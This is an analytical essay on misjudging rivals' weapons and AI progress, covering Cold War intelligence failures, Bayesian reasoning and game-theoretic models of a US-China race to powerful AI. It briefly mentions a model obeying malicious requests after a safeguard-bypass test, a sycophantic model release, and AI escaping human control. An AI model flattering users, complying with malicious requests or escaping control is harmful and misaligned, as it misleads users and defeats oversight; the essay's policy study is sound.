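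American leaders were slow to accept that Germany was not close to an atomic bomb. British intelligence, which had a spy in German scientific publishing, concluded by the end of 1943 that the German work was not leading to a bomb. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, replied that this evidence was "indirect and negative" and that he couldn't accept it as final. That November, an American scientific mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans had not got past research. Groves still seems to have had doubts until the spring of 1945, when Allied troops captured the German uranium and scientists. By then the project's leaders planned to use the bomb on Japan, so they no longer needed a German threat to justify the work. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos when it became clear that Germany was not building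 a bomb.

German intelligence made the opposite mistake and apparently did not know how large the American programme was. By the end of the war, the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were using close to 1% of the electricity generated in the United States. Satellites would make a project of that size much harder to miss today, but analysts would still have to work out what the electricity was being used for.

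### The bomber gap and the missile gap

At an air show near Moscow in 1955, the Soviet air force displayed its new long-range jet bomber, the Bison. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* explains that the same ten aircraft, probably all that existed then, seem to have flown past more than once in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20 and, allowing for aircraft under repair, inferred a fleet of up to 40.

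American analysts went on to forecast 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus 50 that it used as tankers. The air display explains only part of this error. In a 1956 intelligence estimate, analysts admitted that their evidence was "incomplete and sometimes even fragmentary". They therefore relied partly on judgements about how many bombers the Soviet leaders would think they needed, but those leaders were turning to missiles.

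The US Air Force had supplied the forecasts, and it gained most from them because they strengthened its case for more bombers. Washington sped up production of the B-52. In the summer of 1956, U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases, and the pictures showed no Bisons. The CIA also used U-2 pictures of aircraft factories to work out how many bombers the Soviets could be building. By 1958, the gap had disappeared from the estimates. But the public didn't know about the U-2, and according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012), President Eisenhower took heavy criticism for playing down the danger.

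A bigger alarm had already begun. The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Until then American analysts had expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which turned out to be about right. The dramatic new evidence made their estimates worse. They brought the date forward to 1958 or 1959 and began to forecast missiles by the hundred. Garthoff and the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an internal review that Howard Stoertz drafted in 1968, give the main figures:

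| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers expected | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| August 1960 | Up to 700 by mid-1963 | About 209 |
| June 1961 | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| June 1961 (Air Force only) | Up to 1,450 by mid-1966 | Reached this level only in 1971 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 already in place | 4 |

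The analysts knew the missile well, because American radar stations in Turkey and elsewhere tracked its tests. They knew very little about how many missiles the Soviets were making or where they were putting them. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, wrote in a draft briefing in February 1961 that his staff would have preferred to give no numbers. The staff gave numbers anyway because the ICBM was the one threat to American security for which there was no answer. In 1958 and 1959 the CIA also consulted 40 outside missile experts, who had no more evidence about Soviet production than the agency did.

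The available evidence could support opposite conclusions. Soviet ICBM tests stopped for a long period in 1958 and 1959. Air Force intelligence took this to mean that the missile worked and the Soviets were deploying it, while the CIA, the Army and the Navy correctly suspected technical trouble. In April 1960 a small group of analysts reported that the only operational launch site they could identify was the test range, but the forecast for 1961 hardly changed. Stoertz explains that the estimators did not think a lack of firm evidence for missile sites could show that there were none.

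As with the bombers, the Air Force gave the highest figures and had the most to gain from them. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also benefited for a while from boasting about missiles he didn't have. Satellite photographs settled the question in 1961 by showing that the Soviets had deployed only a handful of their bulky first ICBM and were waiting for a better one. Even then, the Air Force's intelligence chief recorded a dissent in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), predicting a faster build-up than the other agencies expected.

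The United States built up its missile force even though the missile gap did not exist. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later said that the United States had been unsure of Soviet intentions and had built its Minuteman and Polaris missiles to be safe, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. By 1971 the Soviet Union had the 1,450 ICBMs that the Air Force had forecast for 1966. Garthoff criticises the analysts for treating Soviet plans as fixed, when those plans might partly have been a response to the American build-up.

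### The Soviet bomb that came early

American intelligence had underestimated the Soviet Union a decade earlier. In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, Steury (2005) observes that the CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet atomic test became more precise but less accurate. In 1946 its analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 was the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

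Western analysts concluded that the Soviet nuclear programme must be slow because the United States and Britain controlled nearly all the known high-grade uranium ore and had restricted exports of the equipment needed to process it. The Soviets, however, were mining poorer ore in the Urals. A spy working as a chemical engineer in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, then reported that a plant there was sending the Soviets 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. American factories made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside a nuclear programme, and this much could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Shipping papers and wartime aerial photographs supported the report, but the analysts discounted it because they believed the Soviets didn't have enough ore for such a programme.

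No armed service was campaigning for the low estimate, but it suited a government that had sent most of its wartime army home and was relying on its monopoly of the bomb. It also let the government neglect the subject. The CIA office responsible wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb. The government learned of its mistake when an American weather plane picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test. President Truman's announcement on 23 September surprised the Soviets too, according to History News Network, because they hadn't known that the United States could detect an explosion. The CIA then overestimated the Soviet arsenal. In August 1950 it credited the Soviet Union with 25 bombs, but Garthoff says the country had no stockpile of ready weapons that year.

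Compton and the CIA's analysts had both judged a rival's bomb program by the American one. Compton assumed that the Germans would make the same choices, and the CIA assumed that the Soviets would need as much time. The CIA did not account for the secrets that Soviet spies had stolen or the advantage of knowing that a bomb could work. An American official who relies on chip export controls to keep China behind in AI makes a similar assumption, that limited access to chips will hold China back, and should test it against reports such as those of DeepSeek's success with limited hardware.

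These cases are famous because the estimates were badly wrong, so they don't show how often intelligence fails. They also don't justify discounting every alarming report, because in the same years American analysts underestimated the Soviet army and medium bomber force.

### Reasons to bluff and reasons to hide

Rivals make these mistakes more likely when they benefit from being misjudged. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström model a small state that may or may not have weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspections. A big power that can't tell whether the state is armed may decide to leave it alone. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the big power would gain 1 by attacking an unarmed state and lose 4 by attacking an armed one. It will hold back whenever it puts the chance of weapons above 20%. An unarmed state can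 therefore get some protection without paying for weapons, so it has less reason to build them. The disadvantage for the big power is that it must decide without knowing whether the state is armed. The bluff is also dangerous for the small state. Iraq's evasiveness towards inspectors helped persuade Washington that it still had chemical and biological weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

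Ambiguity about a decisive AI system would probably protect a state less well than ambiguity about a finished weapon, which deters attack, because rivals have reason to attack soon if they think the system is still unfinished. If they wrongly believe a state is months from superintelligence, it becomes a target without gaining any new means of retaliation. Arnold therefore expects a state in the lead to understate its progress, perhaps using disinformation designed by AI.

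Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long ask in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) when a state should show a rival a secret military capability. Revealing it can bring political gains in peacetime, but it also lets the rival look for a countermeasure. They expect states to hide a capability that would be hard to replace and easy to counter, and to be more willing to reveal it otherwise. A state that finds a secret flaw in an enemy's software has a clear reason to hide it, since the enemy can fix the flaw within days of learning about it. But the owner of an AI model that finds such flaws can advertise that ability without naming any of them. Anthropic did something like this when it announced Mythos Preview. Even such an announcement helps rivals, as the Soviet bomb project showed, because they learn that the capability is possible.

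Companies have their own reasons to exaggerate or hide their progress. A laboratory that looks far ahead can more easily attract investors, customers and government support. But it may also understate what a model can do in order to avoid regulation, or keep its methods secret so that competitors can't copy them. A foreign analyst therefore has to ask whether a company would have made the same claims even if they were false.

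### How far a report should move an estimate

A government can use Bayes' rule to update its estimate of whether a rival has a hidden lead. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that the rival has a secret AI system far ahead of anything public, which means odds of 1 to 19. An informant then reports that such a system exists. The government's analysts think they would get a report like this 60% of the time if the system were real and 10% of the time if it were not, since informants repeat rumours and sometimes invent things. The government multiplies its old odds by the ratio of those two figures, which is 6. The new odds are 6 to 19, or a probability of 24%, so the system is almost five times as likely as before but still probably doesn't exist.

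The result depends heavily on the chance of a false report. If the rival often plants rumours and that chance is 30%, the ratio falls to 2 and the probability rises only to about 10%. A second, equally reliable report would raise the estimate from 24% to about 65% if its source was independent, but it would add nothing if both informants had heard the same rumour.

A search that finds nothing is also evidence, and the missile-gap analysts probably gave it too little weight. If the Soviets had built 20 launch sites, and each had a 10% chance of showing up in the available photographs, the chance of missing all 20 would have been 0.9^20, or about 12%. With only two sites, it would have been 81%. Finding nothing was therefore strong evidence against a large missile force but very weak evidence against a small one, unless the Soviets had put every site where the Americans couldn't look. A single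 secret AI laboratory resembles the small force, so failing to find one should reassure a government much less than failing to find a large missile force.

Whether a government should act at 24% depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let M be the loss from ignoring a system that is real and F the loss from reacting to one that is imaginary. Reacting is better when the probability that the system is real is higher than F / (F + M). If M is nine times F, the threshold is 10%, so a government can sensibly act on a danger it thinks is unlikely. This is the best defence of Groves, who considered a Nazi bomb far worse than some wasted money. But the formula assumes that reacting would prevent the whole loss. If it would prevent only a fifth, the threshold rises to about 36%.

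F also depends on the response. It is small for extra spying and moderate for a larger research budget. For an attack on the rival's data centres, it could include a nuclear war, so a probability high enough to justify extra spying may be far too low to justify an attack.

Garthoff describes how Cold War analysts mixed the question of how likely a threat was with the question of how cautious to be. They leaned towards the worst plausible case because an underestimate might mean defeat, while an overestimate would only mean building more defences than necessary. But the president should have decided how much caution was needed. If analysts raise a 24% estimate to 60% out of caution, and the president then sets a low threshold for acting for the same reason, the government has counted the same danger twice. Overestimating may also do more harm than it seems, since the rival may respond to a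 build-up with one of its own.

### DeepSeek and the unreleased American models

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's best public model on many tests. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in value, as investors wondered whether AI developers would need so many chips. President Trump called the release a wake-up call. Arnold quotes a report in *The Cipher Brief*, a national security publication, that senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The publication took this as a sign that the intelligence agencies hadn't warned them.

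DeepSeek had hidden very little. In December 2024 it had published V3, the model it built R1 on, along with a technical report that put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. The report said this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many commentators treated it as the price of the whole project. The agencies' failure, if there was one, resembles the neglect of the Bitterfeld calcium more than the trick at the Moscow air show, because the information was available but didn't fit what people expected of a Chinese company with restricted access to chips.

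Arnold argues that R1 shows counting chips is not enough. R1 was good evidence that clever methods could save computing power, but much weaker evidence that China had caught up for good. Chinese models have continued to trail by several months on most measures. Exaggerated fears about R1 were fairly easy to correct because anyone could download and test it, but the same fears about an unpublished model could last for years.

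China has to judge the strongest American models even though the leading laboratories hold them back. Public Chinese reactions are few and hard to interpret. The cybersecurity analyst who compared China to a swordsman facing a Gatling gun was reacting to Mythos Preview, whose abilities Anthropic had announced. In September 2026 Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Beijing think tank, said that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) reports that Gao also accused Washington of weaponising AI and suggested that China's control of rare earths could limit what the US military does with it. Gao was speaking about dominance in general at a conference in Malaysia, where a Chinese speaker had good reason to sound resolute, so the remark is weak evidence of what Beijing believes about any particular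 American model.

Other influential people in China may not be worried enough. Delaney finds more scepticism there than in the United States that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics prevail but are wrong, Beijing could be as surprised as Washington was in 1949, even with good spies inside American laboratories. A government surprised like this may then accept poorly supported claims about its rival, as the CIA did when it counted 25 Soviet bombs.

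## Why fear of falling behind produces a race

A government that cannot see its rival's best model usually cannot see whether the rival is holding back either. It has to guess when setting its own pace, and it knows the rival is guessing too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard descriptions of this situation. Both can end in a race, but reassurance could stop the race in only one of them. People who write about AI often confuse the two.

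### Two games that end in a race

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each can get a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whether or not the other stays silent, so both talk and both do worse than if they had kept quiet. In an assurance game, each side likes mutual restraint best and races only because it doubts that the other will hold back.

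Suppose a state in an assurance game values the four possible outcomes as follows, and its rival values them in the same way:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

If the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore better only if p is above two-thirds.

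Suppose each government's trust in the other is 0.8. Restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both hold back. Then one government hears a rumour of a secret training run, and its trust falls to 0.6. Restraint is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so it starts to race, although it still thinks its rival is probably holding back and would prefer that neither raced. The rival sees new data centres going up, loses trust and races as well. Each ends up with 2 instead of 4, and each can point to the other's behaviour as proof that it was right to race.

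A weak rumour is enough to make racing the better choice. By Bayes' rule, a report lowers a government's trust in its rival from 0.8 to 0.6 if the report is only 2.7 times as likely to appear when the rival is racing as when it isn't. A rumour can have this effect even if nobody believes it. A government that knows a rumour about itself is false may still see a 40% chance that its rival has believed it and will race. Its own trust is then 0.6, so racing becomes its better choice too.

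If each state would rather dominate than share a truce, so that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from restraint for any probability p. Proof of the other side's restraint would not help, since each state would race even if it were certain the other would hold back. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a heavy penalty for racing, would stop them.

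Belief in a decisive advantage makes restraint harder even in the assurance game. A state that holds back while its rival races gets a payoff of 0 in the table. If the state expected to lose its independence, that payoff might be −4, and restraint would then require trust above 86%. Trust of 80% would no longer be enough, so the belief could start a race even if the state learned nothing new about its rival.

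### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competing to build the first powerful AI leads teams to skip precautions. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. When μ is high, capability matters more than risk-taking. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

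The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

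The race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, because a team that might be either strong or weak has little reason to gamble. Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones cut corners, and the danger comes from races in which every team is weak. When they also know each other's, the danger comes from close races. At full enmity, a trailing team drops all its precautions, so the leader can keep only as much safety as its lead in capability allows. With a lead of 0.3, its safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. The bottom row shows that knowing a rival's capability can also reduce the danger when the teams are less hostile and risk-taking matters more.

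Adding competitors usually makes disaster more likely. With no information, full enmity and a μ of 2, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60%. Treating a contest among several American laboratories and dozens of Chinese ones as a race between two national teams may therefore understate the danger.

The highest score always wins in this model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the set-up but adds luck. A state's chance of winning becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)), where d is its lead in score and m is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a higher score wins. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. Risk generally rises with m, because states have more reason to cut corners when a small gain in speed is likely to settle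 the outcome.

Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. They may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and abandon their precautions. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, open knowledge is safer than secrecy when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above. If AI progress speeds up further progress, so that a small early lead keeps growing, the race is probably very decisive. Better information about a close rival could then make both sides less careful.

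The historical evidence for this is suggestive at best. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate their model, so the cases can't test it. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed. American spending then rose steeply, and the project went on to its first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Growing certainty about the physics may explain part of the change, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941. Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik as their example of a close race in the open. Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority but reversed himself after the Soviet launch, and an American satellite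 followed four months later.

In an extension of the model, safety depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. The race becomes more dangerous because each state leaves some of the precautions to the other. This version fits AI better than the simpler one, since a trailing country's AI could also escape control or help a terrorist.

Both models treat capability as fixed and leave out war. A large, known gap looks fairly safe in them because the laggard has little to gain by taking risks, but a laggard that fears for its survival might behave differently. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a laggard facing a moderately hostile leader does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the same study finds that a larger gap means more risk between bitter enemies.

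### RAND's models of the race

RAND researchers have tried to work out which of the two games the United States and China are playing. Their paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two identical countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated programme without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one of them builds AGI. The winner gets a benefit, A, and the loser gets a smaller benefit, B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger of misuse, loss of control or war. A country that goes at normal speed against an accelerating rival wins with probability x, which is below one half.

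The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x) × (A − B) is larger than c, and an assurance game if it is smaller. In a made-up example where A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the left side is 2. If c is 1, accelerating alone brings 7, mutual restraint 6, mutual acceleration 5 and restraint against a racer 3, so each country accelerates whatever it expects the other to do. If c is 3, accelerating alone brings 5, mutual restraint 6, mutual acceleration 3 and restraint against a racer 1. Mutual restraint is then the best result for both, and a country should hold back if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do so, the same threshold as in the earlier table.

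If leaders came to believe that AGI would be decisive, the gap between A and B would widen. If it doubled from 8 to 16, a c of 3 would be too low for an assurance game, and the countries would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. If leaders came to see accelerated AI development as more dangerous, c would rise, moving the countries toward an assurance game. The game therefore depends on what both governments believe, and the model assumes that they believe the same things. If Washington thinks c is 1 and Beijing thinks it is 3, Washington races for gain, and Beijing, if it understands this, races because it cannot expect Washington to hold back.

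Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. A country that breaks a truce can then expect its rival to accelerate for good, and this threat can deter both from accelerating if restraint gives them better returns than a race in the meantime. But the threat weakens as AGI gets closer. In the formula, ordinary returns have a weight of p / (1 − p), where p is now the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. The weight falls from 19 when that chance is 95% to 1 when it is 50%. Two governments that could trust each other while AGI seemed distant may therefore lose that trust when they think it is near, even if neither has cheated. The threat also works only if each can detect the other's acceleration.

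*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, played once. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, and each addition strengthens the incentive to compete. Cooperation becomes possible only after Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and the spread of dangerous systems.

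Repeated interaction can support restraint in the 2025 model but makes competition worse in Root's, so two countries that expect to deal with each other for years cannot count on that alone to keep cooperating. In both models, a shared danger gives them a reason to cooperate. The choice of game depends on the size of that danger, which neither model measures.

### The case for staying ahead

In either game, a government that is confident its rival will race does best to race too. That may be the best defence of the USCC's 2024 proposal, which Rendall and colleagues quote as calling for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The defence depends on an estimate of whether China will race, and whether it would still race if the United States held back.

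Anthropic makes a fuller case in its May 2026 paper. It wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls, adopting AI faster and stopping Chinese laboratories from training models on the outputs of American ones. It mainly fears that a Chinese lead would make repression easier, because powerful AI might replace the large numbers of people that surveillance on the scale of Xinjiang still requires. Anthropic also expects that governments could field some new military abilities within weeks of a model acquiring them, which is more plausible for software that finds security flaws than for swarms of drones.

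The paper also argues that a longer lead would be safer, because companies hurry their releases and governments hesitate to regulate when two countries' laboratories are nearly level. To show what is at stake, Anthropic notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test using a common method of getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The test is good evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were weaker, but not that American companies would be more careful with a longer lead.

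The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives that claim some support, since a wide gap in the model lets the leader take more precautions. But the leader has to use the gap for safety, and American companies also race each other. In Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies in 2025 that they might relax their safeguards if others did. A two-year lead over China would not give any of these three companies a lead over the other two.

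Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied this argument in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Bauschard's summary, the essay argues that democracies can slow AI development only by the length of the American lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Amodei writes that those projects would neglect the risk of misaligned AI and that, even if they avoided misalignment, they could enable China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

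Nobody knows exactly how long the American lead is. Estimates in 2026 have ranged from about four months to nine. If American companies slowed down by eight months and the lead was only four, they would fall behind by Amodei's own standard. A cautious government would plan on the low estimate, which leaves little time for safety work. Bauschard objects that Amodei's essay never explains which abilities China would lead in. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of inconsistency for fearing that AI will escape human control but treating Chinese AI as an obedient tool of the state. The second charge seems unfair, since the passage Bauschard quotes mentions both dangers.

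### The case that racing defeats itself

The most ambitious case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants these assumptions and argues that they imply states should not race.

If AI could give one country a decisive advantage, China would see an American project to build it as a threat to its survival and might attack the project or go to war to stop it. Washington could avoid this danger only if Beijing failed to understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if Beijing thought it could win the race itself. But the argument for racing already assumes that Beijing understands the stakes, a project of that size would be hard to hide, and Washington might lose a race that Beijing thinks it can win.

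A system strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage would probably require very fast progress, because rivals could keep up with slow progress. That speed would leave engineers little time to develop methods of control. Even if they succeeded, the few people in command of the system would gain the same overwhelming advantage over their own country, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

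Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They give mutual restraint a value of 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint while the rival races 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. With the payoffs in the earlier table, the threshold is two in three. The two games have the same structure, so the thresholds differ only because of how much worse a race is than restraint.

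Another of their examples shows how a government could disagree. They imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, which it considers as bad as human extinction, so it goes ahead. It would stop only if an agreement could bring the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%, or if it came to see its own project as more dangerous.

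People have disagreed about how bad losing to an enemy would be. Compton, who had feared German atomic bombs in 1943, later recalled concluding that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk destroying humanity by igniting the atmosphere. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials who share that view might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

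Rendall and colleagues reach much the same conclusion as Katzke and Futerman without assuming that superintelligence would be decisive. They note that at most one country can win and that it may not be the United States. They also expect the least cautious developer to set the level of risk for everyone, because developers will disagree about what is safe and only one has to go ahead. Aschenbrenner argued that America could use part of a healthy lead to make its AI safe and then negotiate safety rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that for this to work, China would first have to let the United States reach superintelligence without a fight, and then either give in to pressure or lose its regime at a cost Americans would accept. Washington would also have to want such rules, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

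The argument against racing is weakest on trust. States often fail to agree on arms control because monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance also reveals military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence, since a project to build it would need the largest data centres and would be distinct from ordinary commercial AI. This has become harder to believe since December 2024, because the strongest models are now commercial products and the companies that sell them also use AI to speed up their own research. An inspector might therefore find it hard to tell a bid for superintelligence from ordinary business.

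### Whether a faster race would be safer

The political scientist Sarah Kreps, writing with colleagues, argues that slowing down has its own dangers. Before AGI arrives, governments are unsure what their rivals can do, what they intend and what would provoke them. Kreps compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Fast, visible progress would shorten the dangerous period. AGI might then help leaders misread each other less often by simulating how a blockade or a round of sanctions would look to the other side.

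Brundage thinks the danger comes from speed. Companies already cut corners under commercial pressure. Outside testers once had months with some new models before release, but by 2025 they typically had days or weeks. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, a fault Brundage suggests it could have found before release. When governments rely on such systems for defence, the same haste could lead to a cyberattack, an accidental war or an AI that nobody can shut down.

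They disagree about whether racing would shorten the dangerous period by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk, as Kreps's argument requires. Suppose the chance of a disastrous miscalculation is 2% a year. If racing cut the period from 20 years to ten without changing that yearly chance, the total risk would fall from 33% to 18%, and Kreps would be right to want the shorter period. But if racing also doubled the yearly chance to 4%, the total risk over ten years would be 34%, and the extra speed would have gained nothing.

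The two also have very different timetables. Kreps, writing in 2025, expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years. Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been closer to Brundage's forecast, at least on tasks with checkable answers. If the ambiguous period will be short anyway, shortening it further has less benefit.

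Kreps also assumes that governments and competing companies can follow each other's progress through published test results, computing power and similar signs. This visibility probably matters more than speed, and the race itself undermines it. Kreps accepts that a country may put itself at a disadvantage if it discloses its progress and its rival doesn't. Even full disclosure by both sides might not be safe, since in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues full disclosure is most dangerous when two rivals are close and the race is decisive. However, Kreps is mainly worried about wars that start by mistake, while the race models are about accidents with the technology. Openness could therefore reduce the risk of accidental war while increasing the risk of accidents with the technology.

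### Whether China is racing towards superintelligence

China is certainly competing in AI. Anthropic describes tens of billions of dollars in state support for AI and semiconductors, and Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the American export controls. Chinese military planners speak of "intelligentised" forces that would catch up with and then surpass the American military. But a country can do all this without trying to build superintelligence before anyone else. Anthropic also mentions China's AI+ Initiative, which prioritises spreading AI through the economy and the state, and its interest in "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines. Those priorities suit a government that expects to gain more from using AI widely than from a single breakthrough.

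Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders do not talk publicly as if they were trying to reach it before the United States. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have better information than the public and stand to gain from the alarm, as the US Air Force did during the bomber gap. Their interest doesn't show that the claim of a race is false, and some of the people who make it surely believe it.

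China's shortage of chips makes its behaviour harder to interpret. A government that wanted superintelligence but lacked the computing power might also publish its models, promote practical uses and say little about its ambitions. The absence of a crash programme is therefore weaker evidence of restraint in China than it would be in the United States. A clearer sign of China's intentions would be Beijing taking scarce chips from most developers and giving them to one laboratory, or leading researchers ceasing to publish. So far China has spread its chips among dozens of companies, which would make a crash programme less effective.

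Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving away from open models and keeping their best ones to themselves. This may be a sign of growing secrecy, or the laboratories may simply want to earn money from the models, as American companies do. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Companies could also bring China into the race without a government decision, since Chinese laboratories are already trying to build the most advanced models for their own reasons.

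This evidence suggests that Beijing wants to be a leading AI power, but it does not establish that Beijing would refuse mutual restraint on superintelligence. China can read American aims more easily than the United States can read Chinese ones. Both the USCC's proposal and the president's slogan about winning AI suggest that the United States is racing. But Washington has loosened some chip controls, allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd in an all-out race. A Chinese official who gave more weight to the proposal and the slogan than to the chip sales could easily put the chance of American restraint below two-thirds, and would then have a reason to race even if China had not been racing before.

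## Attacking before a rival's lead matures

A state that expects to lose a race can try to stop its rival from finishing. In August 2026 CNAS urged the US government to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to keep China from developing AGI. The report's author, former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, wants the government to consider military strikes on Chinese data centres, as Wilkins reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026). Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to a French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. A government might still order them if it thought waiting was worse.

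### Why a deal can fail when both sides want one

War is hard to explain as a rational choice because it destroys part of what the sides are fighting over. If one state has an 80% chance of conquering a territory, both would do better to divide it roughly 80–20 and avoid the deaths and expense of fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons such deals fail. Each side keeps secrets about its strength and has reasons to exaggerate it. And a state may be unable to make a credible promise, because no higher authority will force it to keep its word.

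For most of the past two decades, political scientists have treated preventive war as a commitment problem, according to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*. The declining state would gladly accept a promise of restraint, but both sides know that the rising state will want to break it later. On this account, war results from the lack of a guarantee that the rising state will keep its promise, not from its growth alone.

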